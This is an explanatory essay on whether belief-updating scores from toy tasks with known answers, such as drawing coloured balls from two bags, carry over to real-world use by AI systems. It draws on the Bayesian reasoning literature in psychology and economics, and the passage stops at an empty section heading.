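# Do Toy Environments with Known Answers Predict How AI Systems Update Their Beliefs in Real Use?

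## Toy environments, exact scoring and kinds of transfer

Belief updating means revising a belief when new information arrives. A doctor updates when a blood test comes back, and an AI system updates when it reads an error log and shifts probability from one suspected bug to another. Bayes' rule is probability theory's standard for how far the belief should move. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have compared people's updates with this standard, mostly using bags of coloured balls or poker chips. In one of the first such studies, *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that people usually moved their estimates less than the rule prescribes. Researchers have since given the same puzzles to language models. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) had several versions of ChatGPT guess which of two bingo cages a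 sample of balls came from.

The bags are a toy environment, a task in which the experimenter specifies the whole generating process, meaning the probabilistic rule that produces both the hidden fact and the evidence about it. Anyone who knows that rule can compute the correct belief after every ball. Doctors and coding agents work in an open-world setting, where nobody has a full list of the possible explanations or knows the true probability of the evidence under each. It is unclear whether a score on the bags predicts how a system will handle evidence in a hospital or a code base. In *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, the economist Daniel Benjamin (2018) reviewed half a century of research on people. He judged that abstract laboratory tasks typically give the cleanest evidence of error, because the experimenter controls the random process and the information, but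 he urged caution in generalising any bias that lacks evidence from the field.

AI developers would benefit if scores in toy environments predicted how systems update their beliefs in real use. A toy environment can produce ten thousand new problems in an afternoon, each with a known answer, while a forecast of next year's inflation can't be scored for a year. If toy scores are informative, developers can find systematic updating errors before release and perhaps train them away. Otherwise, a good score gives developers unjustified confidence in the system.

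People who oversee AI have the same worry about testing in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that automated tests in controlled environments often overestimate how useful a system is in practice. It describes a growing effort to ensure external validity, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this gap between test results and practical usefulness among the field's persistent difficulties. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also includes external validity among the scientific standards for model evaluations in a safety framework that draws on the European Union's Code of Practice.

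### The two bags

One bag holds 70% red balls and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a fair coin, then draws twelve balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

Three quantities settle the matter. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, here 0.5 for each bag. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true: the mostly red bag yields eight reds and four blues about 23.1% of the time, the mostly blue bag about 0.8% of the time. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Bayes' rule connects the three most simply when the probabilities take the form of odds:

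posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are 1 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each blue ball multiplies them by 3/7. The four blues cancel four of the reds, which leaves (7/3)^4, or about 29.6 to 1. The probability of the mostly red bag is therefore 29.6/30.6, or about 0.97.

Most people guess far lower, usually 70% or 80%, according to Ward Edwards, who co-wrote the 1966 paper and is the source of the example. Part of the difficulty may be that only the surplus of reds over blues counts. Two reds in two draws are exactly as strong evidence as 51 reds in 100. Benjamin notes that this feels wrong to nearly everyone.

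### From an answer to a weight

Suppose a person, or a language model, answers 0.75. That is too low, but "too low by 0.22" is a poor description of the error, since a gap of 0.22 means something different near 0.5 than near 1. Economists mostly use a regression that goes back to David Grether. In *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* (Grether, 1980), he tested the psychologists' claim that people ignore prior information. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and each term can then carry a weight of its own:

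log posterior odds = a + c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds + error

A perfect Bayesian has c = 1, d = 1 and a = 0. The constant a measures any consistent bias towards one bag. In the two-bag case, the prior odds are 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the prior drops out and, ignoring a, any error appears in c. An answer of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, while the correct odds are 29.6 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.10 and 3.39, so c is 1.10/3.39, or 0.32, which means the answer treats the evidence as about a third as strong as it is. An answer of 0.70 gives a c of exactly 0.25, as if the person had seen one surplus red ball instead of four.

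A weight c below 1 on the evidence is called underinference, or conservatism in older work, and a weight above 1 is called overinference. Someone who answers 0.99, for example, has a weight of about 1.36. The weight d applies to the prior in the same way. If the experimenter picks the mostly red bag only one time in ten, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the probability after the same twelve balls should be 0.77. A person who weighs the balls correctly but gives the prior half its proper weight will say 0.91, an error called base-rate neglect. The same person can show both underinference and base-rate neglect, because c and d can both be below 1, so an experimenter has to vary the priors as well as the samples to tell the two apart.

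Elicitation, the method a researcher uses to obtain a belief, affects what a weight means. The researcher may use a stated number, a choice between bets or the probabilities a language model gives to its next word. Grether's subjects saw six draws and guessed which of two cages had produced them, without stating probabilities. The coefficients from a regression on such guesses also depend on how erratic the guessing is, so researchers cannot read them directly as c and d. Benjamin uses c and d only to describe answers to a given problem, not as fixed traits of the person, so a weight of 0.32 on twelve balls describes one answer to one problem.

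### Why exact scoring needs the generating process

The figure of 0.97 depends on the whole set-up, including details that look minor. If each bag held only twenty balls and the person drawing did not put them back, the mostly blue bag would contain only six reds. It could not have produced eight, so the correct answer would be 1, even though the twelve balls drawn are the same. To score an answer exactly, a researcher must therefore know how the evidence was produced as well as what it was.

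Experimenters chose bags and cages for this reason. Psychologists in the 1970s often used stories instead, such as a short description of a man who might be an engineer or a lawyer. Grether, quoted by Mu and colleagues, objected that verbal descriptions make it hard to control what information the subject receives. Readers may bring their own beliefs about engineers to the story, and the researcher cannot put a likelihood on those beliefs. Mu and colleagues regard the cages as a reasonable stand-in for more serious problems such as medical diagnosis, but they point out that most diagnoses have no objectively correct answer. Studies of AI diagnosis score answers against the judgment of a panel of expert physicians, so a low score may mean poor reasoning or only disagreement with the panel.

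Knowing the posterior also lets a researcher measure how much a mistake lowers the chance of winning. Someone who picks the wrong bag when the posterior is 0.97 wins 3% of the time, while a Bayesian would win 97%. At a posterior of 0.52, the same mistake lowers the chance of winning by four percentage points. Counting how often a subject agrees with Bayes' rule would treat the two mistakes as equal, so Mu and colleagues instead divide the subject's expected chance of winning by the best achievable chance.

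### What researchers can score without it

The most obvious way to check a stated probability outside a toy environment is to wait for the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625 if the event occurs and 0.5625 if it does not. Over many repeats of the two-bag sample, the person who says 0.75 averages about 0.08 and the perfect Bayesian about 0.03. But in the 3% of rounds where the sample came from the mostly blue bag, the worse answer gets the better score. In an open-world setting, nobody knows the best achievable average either, so an average of 0.08 may be excellent if the questions were hard or poor if they were easy.

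Calibration compares probabilities with frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them will happen. However, a forecaster can be calibrated without using the evidence. A person who ignores the balls and always says 50% has a weight on the evidence of zero but is still perfectly calibrated, because the coin picks each bag half the time.

A set of beliefs is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability, whether or not it is accurate. Giving rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance is incoherent, and we can tell this without knowing whether it rains. Benjamin describes a less obvious case from experiments, in which people's beliefs about ten coin flips imply, correctly, that nine heads is about ten times as likely as ten heads. The same people think that after nine heads in a row, tails is about twice as likely as heads on the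 next flip, which implies a factor of at least twenty and so contradicts their other belief. Coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong, as when someone gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails.

The martingale property is that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals their present belief, so nobody can predict the direction of the next change. An analyst who says 60% today and expects to say 80% on Friday should say 80% now. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate the property with two tosses of a fair coin. The probability of two heads starts at 25%. After the first toss, it is equally likely to be 50% or zero, which average to 25%.

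From this they derive a test that does not require knowing the correct beliefs. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. For a Bayesian, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty. In the coin example, total movement is 5/16 if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails. The average is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty at the start. A forecaster whose beliefs move far more than their uncertainty falls, over many questions, is not updating properly, even if no one knows what the right forecasts were. But the person who says 50% for every sample of balls passes both this test and the coherence check. Of the four checks, only the Brier score penalises this person, and we can tell that the score is bad only by comparing it with a better forecaster's score on the same questions.

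### Four meanings of "toy results generalise"

The claim that toy environments predict real use can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) argue that no experiment is valid everywhere, and that researchers must name the populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts to which a result should apply. For belief updating, that means specifying the AI systems, the kind of evidence, the measure and the setting, because "real use" alone is too vague to test.

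Transfer of level, the most demanding claim, holds if a score in the toy environment equals the score in real use, or if a stable rule converts one into the other. For example, a model with a weight of 0.32 on balls would have the same weight, or a predictable multiple of it, on company earnings reports. Measurements of many models in both settings would support the claim if they fell along one curve, and would refute it if models with the same toy weight had widely different weights in use. But measuring a real-world weight requires knowing the real-world likelihood. Benjamin notes that most field evidence on people comes from gambling, lotteries and sports, where researchers know the true probabilities or can estimate them well. Elsewhere they have to use something like the Brier score.

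Transfer of direction requires only the same kind of error in both settings. If a model underinfers from balls and its forecasts also move too little on news, that supports the claim; if it overreacts to the news, the claim fails for that model and that target. Many economists think laboratory experiments should be expected to predict only direction. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that few experimenters expect the size of a laboratory effect to hold elsewhere, and that the direction can hold under much weaker conditions. For the size to carry over, the effect of a cause must be linear and must not depend on other circumstances. For the direction to carry over, the cause need only push the same way throughout, with nothing in the new setting to reverse it. Their argument is less helpful here because it concerns the effect of changing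 something, such as adding bidders to an auction, whereas underinference is a shortfall from a fixed benchmark. A small change in the weight a model gives to evidence, from 0.9 to 1.1, turns underinference into overinference.

Transfer of ranking means that models that score better in the toy environment also do better in real use. This is all a buyer needs to know to choose between two models. A strong correlation between the two settings across many models would support it, and a substantially different order would refute it. Image recognition offers an encouraging precedent. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the order of models on one dataset largely held on others, even on one that researchers had built to be as different as possible, although the accuracy figures did not replicate. Hardt does not think this stability extends to the broad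 benchmarks now used for language models. Those models have seen unknown amounts of material resembling the test, and adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can change the order at the top.

Level can transfer from a toy task to real use even when direction and ranking do not. Suppose three imaginary models have weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on balls, where 1 is correct, and real use adds 0.5 to each, giving 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The level transfers perfectly, because adding 0.5 to a model's weight on balls gives its weight in real use. But all three models underinfer on balls and none does in real use, and the worst model on balls becomes the best.

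Training transfers if improvement taught in the toy environment appears in other tasks. To test this, a researcher can train one copy of a model on problems about drawing balls, give another copy an equal amount of unrelated training, and compare them on tasks with a different subject and a different generating process. A gain over the second copy supports transfer. A gain confined to puzzles that resemble the training set counts against it, as does evidence that the model learned to make bold updates about balls and now makes them about rumours too. There is some reason for hope from research on people, since Benjamin cites work suggesting that instructional games produce lasting reductions in bias across kinds of decision. Training could transfer even if toy scores predicted nothing about untrained models, because practice on balls might teach a broadly useful habit, such as asking how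 likely the evidence would be if the favoured explanation were false.

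## Why correct updating in one world can be wrong in another

Someone judging the two bags knows how the evidence arises, while doctors and coding agents usually do not. The theoretical case against transfer starts from this difference, and one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory was among those who pointed it out.

### Small worlds

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, uses the example of a cook making an omelette to explain decisions. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage lists all six outcomes of these three acts and the egg's two possible states, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five good eggs destroyed. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage allows for four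 states instead of two.

A problem cut down to this size is a small world, where a person can follow the proverb "Look before you leap" and settle in advance what to do in every case. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to attempt this for a whole life, and beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. People have to isolate small worlds from larger problems, and Savage had no general rule for doing it well. The two bags are a small world because twelve draws can come out in only 4,096 sequences, and a patient person could write down the correct belief for each one before seeing a ball.

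The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Bayes' rule is justified as the rational way to learn only in small worlds, where people can examine every possibility beforehand. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another. On Binmore's reading, people reach this consistency by imagining every course the evidence might take, asking what they would believe after each, and adjusting the answers until they fit together. They have a prior only once they have done this, and Bayes' rule then just means they don't have to memorise all the answers. Binmore thinks that people who could not examine every possibility beforehand would be foolish not to think again when something unforeseen happens, even if they end up with beliefs that Bayes' rule would not have produced.

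Many scholars would reply that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities, and so must follow the usual rule for conditional probability. Binmore answers that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether an event nobody considered should change how a person reasons about everything connected with it.

### The bag nobody mentioned

Correct arithmetic can give the wrong probability when a hypothesis is missing. Suppose there is a third bag, half red and half blue, which nobody has mentioned but which is as likely to be picked as either of the other two. After eight reds and four blues, the probability of the mostly red bag is 0.64. Someone who knows of only the first two bags would calculate 0.97, even with no mistakes in the arithmetic.

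More evidence can make this worse. In a hundred draws from the half-and-half bag, one colour outnumbers the other by about eight on average. A person who considers only the two listed bags will then be 99.9% sure that the draws came from a bag nobody used. Theorems show that a Bayesian's beliefs converge on the truth as evidence accumulates, but they don't apply here because the half-and-half bag is not on the person's list. Binmore points out that the theorems require a finite list of possibilities, each with a prior above zero.

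A careful person might still notice that neither explanation fits. The mostly red bag would yield 54 or fewer reds in a hundred draws less than once in a thousand tries, and the mostly blue bag would almost never yield as many as 54. A coding agent considering two suspected bugs needs to notice the same kind of mismatch if the real cause is a faulty clock on the test machine, because even flawless updating only moves probability between those two bugs. A toy environment that always lists every possible explanation never tests for this.

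### Three sources of error

A bad decision in an open-world setting can have three sources:

- A model error is a wrong picture of the process that produces the evidence, such as a missing bag.
- A computation error is a wrong calculation from that picture, such as giving the evidence a third of its proper weight.
- An action error is a choice that doesn't fit the belief. A person who gives the mostly red bag a probability of 0.84 should refuse a bet that wins £1 if it is the right bag and loses £10 if it isn't.

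Economists call people "quasi-Bayesian" if they have the wrong model but update perfectly within it. Benjamin notes that theorists like this assumption because standard Bayesian math still works and the person's beliefs, though wrong, are logically consistent.

A toy task mainly measures computation error when researchers tell subjects the process. Subjects don't have to infer the model, and if they only have to state a probability, they don't have to choose an action either. Other errors are still possible, since subjects can misread or disbelieve the instructions, and some tasks, like Grether's, require a guess instead of a probability. Researchers can also test for model error in a toy environment by hiding the contents of the bags and letting subjects infer them from earlier draws. The correct answer would still be computable as long as the researchers had specified how they filled the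 bags.

Sam Savage, Leonard Savage's son, thinks computation still matters even if the model is usually the harder part. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he agrees that it is naive to model an economy like a game of dice, but he argues that small worlds teach things about large ones, as paper aeroplanes teach things about flight. An accountant has to know that 1 + 1 = 2, though knowing it isn't enough to make someone an accountant. If updating works like this, a low score on the bags is a bad sign, though a high score proves little. The analogy holds only if a low score reveals a missing skill, and half a century ago two researchers gave a reason to doubt that it does.

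### If every draw is reported twice

Winkler and Murphy (1973), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, suggested that people may look conservative in the laboratory because they reason sensibly outside it. In the bag experiments, each draw is independent once the bag is fixed, the contents never change, and the subject learns the colour of every ball without error. Real evidence often lacks all three properties. Several items may repeat the same information, the situation may change as evidence comes in, and the person reporting may be careless or, in their example, colour-blind. In each case, the evidence is worth less than the same number of clean, independent draws, so a sensible person learns to discount it. Subjects may apply this habit to the unfamiliar bags and update too little.

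Repetition is the simplest of these to work through. Suppose the person drawing the balls calls out every colour twice, so that eight reports of red and four of blue come from six draws, four red and two blue. The surplus of reds is then two instead of four, so the odds on the mostly red bag are (7/3)^2, or about 5.4 to 1, and the correct probability is about 0.84. The table shows how much weight each answer implicitly gives the evidence in the two cases, where the correct weight is 1.

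| Answer | Weight if there were twelve separate draws | Weight if there were six draws, each reported twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The correct answer is 0.97 if the draws were separate and 0.84 if they were doubled. Answering 0.84 in the first case underinfers badly, and answering 0.97 in the second counts all the evidence twice. A system that learns from separate draws to raise the weight it gives evidence from 0.5 to 1 will therefore get worse at doubled reports unless it also learns to recognise them. The original answer of 0.84 may even come from two errors that cancel, failing to notice the doubling and giving evidence half its weight, in which case correcting only the second makes the final belief worse.

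The other differences have a similar effect. If someone tosses the coin again after the sixth ball to decide which bag to use from then on, only the last six balls are evidence about the current bag. A person who suspects such changes is right to give old evidence less weight. Language models might learn similar habits from text in which many outlets repeat the same news story.

The experiments Winkler and Murphy cite partly support their explanation. When DuCharme and Peterson replaced the poker chips with the heights of men and women, which subjects knew from everyday life, conservatism fell by about half. But Chinnis and Peterson tested directly whether people update too little because they expect the process to change, and their results appeared to refute the idea. Winkler and Murphy replied that the changes in that experiment were too simple to represent real ones. This may be so, but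 a defender of their explanation could say the same of any laboratory test that contradicted it.

Murphy, Snapper and Peterson showed experienced forecasters sets of nine weather charts from past days. In one procedure, the forecasters looked at all nine charts and stated a probability of rain or snow. In the other, they judged the likelihood ratio of each chart, and the experimenters combined the ratios with Bayes' rule. The directly stated probabilities moved less, which many psychologists at the time would have called conservative, but they scored better on average against the actual weather. The information in the charts presumably overlapped, and multiplying the ratios counts shared information more than once unless the forecaster allows for it when judging each chart. Scoring better than the formal method doesn't show that the forecasters' direct judgments gave the charts the right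 weight.

Winkler and Murphy proposed a way to test whether a person underinfers or overinfers from real-world evidence. A researcher can take the likelihood ratio implied by the person's change of belief, raise it to various powers, and see which power gives the best scores on real outcomes. A best power above 1 means the person was underinferring, and one below 1 means they were overinferring. The method gives a rough real-world weight without requiring the true likelihoods, but it needs many outcomes and assumes that one power suits all the evidence.

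### Benjamin's reply

Benjamin makes three objections to this argument in his review. The first is that hardly anyone knows what real-world random processes look like. Winkler and Murphy assume that successive pieces of real evidence tend to agree, which would explain underinference. Other researchers have defended the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is more likely after a run of heads, by assuming that real events tend to alternate. If theorists can change their assumptions about the real world to fit each bias, they can excuse any bias.

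His second objection is that some errors persist even in settings everyone understands. People have plenty of experience with coins, yet they still commit the gambler's fallacy when an experimenter tells them a coin is fair.

The third and most fundamental objection is that people's beliefs depend on which question the experimenter asks. If people reasoned as though some other process produced the evidence, their answers should be consistent with that process. But the people in the coin-flip example held beliefs about ten flips that contradicted their beliefs about the next flip, and no single process could make both correct.

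These objections seriously weaken the claim that people are good Bayesians outside the laboratory. But 0.84 is still the correct answer when each draw is reported twice, even if every subject who gives it is simply bad at probability. Winkler and Murphy concluded that the evidence could not settle whether people are conservative in realistic situations, and allowed that they might be very conservative. Their argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that we cannot tell from a weight measured on independent draws alone whether someone will update too much or too little elsewhere.

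### Doubting the experimenter

Subjects might also discount the evidence because they don't fully trust the person presenting it. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, point out that subjects in the classic experiments had some reason for doubt. The draws were often not random, because the experimenter could tell the chips apart by touch and pick the desired colour.

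To see what mild distrust would do, Corner and colleagues simulated a subject who treats each ball as a report from a witness who gets the colour right 60% of the time. A report of red then has a probability of 0.54 if the bag is 70% red and 0.46 if it is 30% red, so each red multiplies the odds by only 1.17 instead of 2.33. The simulated subject is a perfect Bayesian but looks very conservative. The model also reproduces Phillips and Edwards's finding that people are more conservative with 70% bags than with 60% bags, but the difference is tiny. The simulated subject gives each ball about 0.19 of its full weight with 70% bags and 0.20 with 60% bags.

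Under the same model, the typical answer of 0.75 in the twelve-ball problem would be about right for a subject who thought that one report in three gave the wrong colour. That is a lot of doubt for what Corner and colleagues describe as a mundane reaction to being in an experiment. A bigger problem is that this kind of distrust can only make people update less, whereas Benjamin's meta-analysis finds that people overinfer when the two bags have similar contents. It doesn't explain the gambler's fallacy either, since a subject who suspected a biased coin would expect a run of heads to continue. Distrust probably explains at most part of the underinference. Corner and colleagues suggest letting subjects draw the balls themselves to see whether conservatism disappears, and they cite an earlier study in which a similar change reduced apparent base-rate neglect.

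A language model can't draw the balls itself and has only the prompt's description of what happened. If it gives the evidence little weight, the researcher has to find out whether it miscalculated or assumed a different process from the one described.

### What two settings must share

These arguments all describe ways a result might fail to carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that research on generalisation mostly lists such "threats" and rarely states the conditions under which a result does carry over. They call a result transportable if those conditions hold. They draw a diagram of what causes what, mark every part that might work differently in the new setting, and assume the unmarked parts are the same in both. Mathematical rules then determine whether the result can be transferred and what researchers must measure in the new setting to transfer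 it. For example, if a drug works better in the young and the new city has an older population, researchers can measure the effect in each age group and reweight by the ages in the new city. This works if age is the only relevant difference, but not if the drug also acts differently on people of the same age in the new city.

Pearl and Bareinboim developed the theory for the effects of treatments, but the same reasoning helps with belief updating. Suppose a language model gives separate draws a weight of 0.5, and a researcher wants to know how it will treat news reports. The two settings could differ in how the evidence arises and in how the model turns evidence into belief.

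If only the evidence differs between two worlds, a researcher can convert the model's score from one to the other. Suppose the model gives every report half its face value, whatever the subject. A fact reported once then gets half the weight it should, a fact reported twice gets the right weight, and a fact reported four times gets twice the weight it should. The error changes from underreaction to overreaction, but the researcher can calculate it by multiplying the weight per report by the number of reports of each fact. This requires measuring how often the news repeats itself.

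The weight of 0.5 measured with balls doesn't show how the model weighs news if it treats the two kinds of evidence differently. It might discount balls because they look like a trick question, but take news at face value. Researchers can check for this inside the toy environment by changing the cover story while keeping the probabilities the same, and by duplicating some of the reports, with and without telling the model. If the model's weight changes with the story, it has no single weight that could carry over to real use.

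Even if a model passes these checks, the researcher still needs to know how much real reports overlap, and in most open-world settings nobody knows this. The researcher can estimate the conversion from outcomes, as Winkler and Murphy proposed, but this requires the real-world scores that the toy environment was supposed to predict. In that case, the toy score saves work only if the conversion estimated on one set of models also holds for the next.

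## How people's measured biases change with the laboratory task

The weight a person gives to evidence can carry over to real use only if it is fairly stable. Researchers can check this in the laboratory. Over sixty years, they have varied the number of draws, the payment, the story and the question while still knowing the correct answer.

### A weight for every sample size

Phillips and Edwards ran three experiments: one on priors and evidence, one on payoffs and one on ways of answering. Subjects underinferred about equally whatever the priors and however many balls they had seen, but less so when each ball was less informative. They came closest to Bayes' rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. Payment helped them learn. A linear payoff, which rewards people for exaggerating their confidence, produced the most nearly Bayesian estimates but also considerable overestimation, presumably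 because the incentive to exaggerate offset the usual caution.

Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. This corresponds to a weight on evidence of 0.2 to 0.5. Edwards thought the main cause was "misaggregation", in which people understand what each observation means by itself but combine the observations badly.

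Benjamin pooled the results of 16 papers in which the two bags were mirror images, like the 70/30 bags. With equal priors, the average weight on evidence was 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid participants for accuracy. In the twelve-ball problem, those weights produce answers of 66% and 78%, when the correct answer is 97%. After a single draw, however, the average weight was 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. With one draw and equal priors, there is nothing to combine, so misaggregation can't fully explain the underweighting. But Edwards would have expected the much lower weights for larger samples.

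Kahneman and Tversky, psychologists whose work shifted the field from problems about bags to problems about stories, produced the most extreme version of this result. They described two decks of cards to subjects, one with two-thirds of its cards marked "a" and the other with one-third, and gave different groups samples of different sizes. Benjamin reports the median answers, which we can use to calculate the weights in the last column.

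| Cards marked "a" and "b" | Correct answer | Median answer | Weight on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The subjects seem to have looked at the proportion of "a" cards, which is two-thirds in every row, and ignored the number of cards. In most other experiments people take some account of sample size. But Benjamin found nine papers that varied only the sample size, and all nine reported more underinference from larger samples. A weight of 0.31 therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of twelve cards as well as on the subjects' reasoning.

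Even the way draws are grouped affects people's final beliefs, though it wouldn't affect a Bayesian's. Shu and Wu showed people the same ten draws one, two or five at a time, and those who saw them one at a time ended with different beliefs from the others.

### Payment, practice and the people taking part

Grether returned to experiments with bags and balls at a time when many psychologists doubted they could learn anything from them. He wanted to know whether Kahneman and Tversky's findings would hold when subjects were paid, had experience with the task and could see the process for themselves. He drew the balls in front of his subjects and paid some of them a bonus for correct guesses. Two-thirds of the balls in one cage were of a given type, compared with half in the other. The prior probability that the balls came from the first cage was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

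Suppose the prior is one-third and four of the six draws are of that type. The sample matches the first cage exactly, but the probability that it came from that cage is only 0.41, so the second cage is the better guess. Kahneman and Tversky had argued that people judge by this kind of resemblance, which they called representativeness. Grether's results were generally consistent with this: when a sample exactly matched a cage, people favoured that cage more than the probabilities justified. However, two similar experiments that Grether published in 1992 gave much more equivocal results, and Benjamin's pooled estimate of the effect was close to zero, though too imprecise to settle whether the effect exists.

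Base-rate neglect has been a more consistent finding. In Benjamin's pooled data, the average weight on the prior was 0.60, and 0.43 in the paid experiments. At those weights, people treat a prior of 10% as if it were 21% and 28% respectively. The paid experiments showed less underinference but more base-rate neglect. They may have differed from the others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that money caused either change, but it does make it hard to blame the errors on lack of effort. The direction isn't universal either. In seven bag experiments that varied the prior, people gave it too little weight in five and too much in two. Two of Grether's later studies found opposite results.

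Benjamin judges that experience typically reduces bias without removing it, although he knows of no systematic overview. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Donnell and DuCharme told subjects the correct probability after each of sixty problems, and the subjects stopped underinferring, mostly within the first ten. But they overinferred on a new problem that untrained people tend to get right. Donnell and DuCharme concluded that the subjects had learned to give more extreme answers, not to draw better inferences. The training would have seemed completely successful if the researchers had tested only the original problems.

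Most subjects have been students. Benjamin thinks student samples probably understate the biases of the wider population, because students often do better than less educated groups. Few researchers, however, have compared the size of the biases across populations. Some biases also shrink when experimenters write "100 rounds in 1,000" instead of "10%". Some psychologists argue that people see frequencies more often than percentages outside the laboratory. If so, experiments with percentages would exaggerate those biases.

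People may also update differently when they care about the answer. Möbius, Niederle and colleagues gave subjects an IQ test, then four signals about whether they had scored in the top half, each correct 75% of the time. By Benjamin's account, the subjects gave good news a weight of 0.27 and bad news 0.17, but showed no base-rate neglect. In the researchers' preferred sample, subjects who judged a robot's performance instead of their own underinferred less and treated good and bad news alike. Among similar experiments, Benjamin counts three papers that found more weight on good news, three that found more weight on bad news in at least some conditions, and five that found no difference. He could not explain the mixed results by the priors or the type of signal.

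### Accountants and traders

People may reason better about familiar subjects, in which case the bag experiments would exaggerate their errors. Eger and Dickhaut (1982) tested this with accounting students in *An Examination of the Conservative Information-Processing Bias in an Accounting Framework*. According to Benjamin, the students underinferred less when the problem was about accounting than when it was abstract.

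In *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?*, Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000) compared a story about asset markets with an equivalent problem about balls and bingo cages. People neglected base rates in both versions, but more with the story. With the story, prices also followed the valuations of the traders who expected the highest dividends, so when those traders were biased, prices were strongly biased too. In the bingo-cage version, prices followed these valuations less closely and were less distorted.

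The two results are compatible because one concerns how much weight people give to new evidence and the other concerns how they use the prior. A familiar story might lead people to pay more attention to new evidence. This would reduce bias in people who infer too little from the evidence, but increase it in people who already give the prior too little weight. Neither experiment establishes this explanation. Still, researchers can't safely assume that realistic tasks reduce bias, and those who use a realistic frame need to measure the weights on both the evidence and the prior.

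### Diagnosis and forecasting

Changing the question can reverse the direction of people's errors even when the evidence stays the same. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), participants judged firms that were either good or bad. Monthly share-price growth averaged 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones, with known random variation around each average. Participants saw one month's growth and, in separate parts of the experiment, estimated how likely the firm was to be good and predicted the next month's growth.

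The correct percentage chance that a firm is good and its correct expected growth next month are always the same number. Suppose half of all firms are good, the standard deviation is 100 and growth this month is 80. The probability that the firm is good is then about 57%, so expected growth next month is 57% of 100 plus 43% of 0, which is 57. The instructions included this conversion, and participants had to pass a test on it.

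The table shows how far the average answer moved from the prior in the direction of the evidence, in points.

| Version | Participants | Correct movement | Inferring the firm's type | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast next month's growth | 279 | 23.3 | 14.3 | 32.7 |
| Forecast an outcome fixed by the firm's type | 100 | 23.1 | 13.4 | 34.1 |
| Signals are only "up" or "down" | 140 | 18.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 |

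In the main version, 61% of inferences moved too little and 54% of forecasts moved too much. The second version rules out the explanation that participants expected growth to persist from month to month, because its outcome depended only on whether the firm was good.

Participants apparently used different shortcuts for the two questions. They left the prior unchanged in 30% of inferences. In forecasting, 20% of answers were 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if the firm's type were certain, and another 12% repeated the growth figure the participant had just seen. Fan and colleagues reduced forecasting to a single easy step by showing participants their own inferences while they made the forecasts, but this had little effect. The researchers suggest that people anchor on whichever number most resembles the one they are asked for.

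The gap between forecasts and inferences is more robust than the overreaction in forecasts. In the third version, which is closest to the two-bag task, forecasts still moved further than inferences, but the gap was only marginally significant and forecasts moved too little on average. Average overreaction also disappeared from the main version when Fan and colleagues dropped answers that fell outside the range from 0 to 100 or moved the wrong way. Even so, a test of inference is a poor guide to forecasting. A coding agent infers which bug caused a failure and forecasts whether the next test will pass, but nearly all the bag experiments test only inference.

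Other economists look for the conditions that make people overreact or underreact within diagnosis itself, such as the number of possible states and the strength of the signals. Fan and colleagues cite work of this kind by Ba, Bohren and Imas. If the number of states matters, a task with two bags is unrepresentative, since a doctor or a programmer usually has more than two explanations to consider.

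### Thefts, white balls and useless clues

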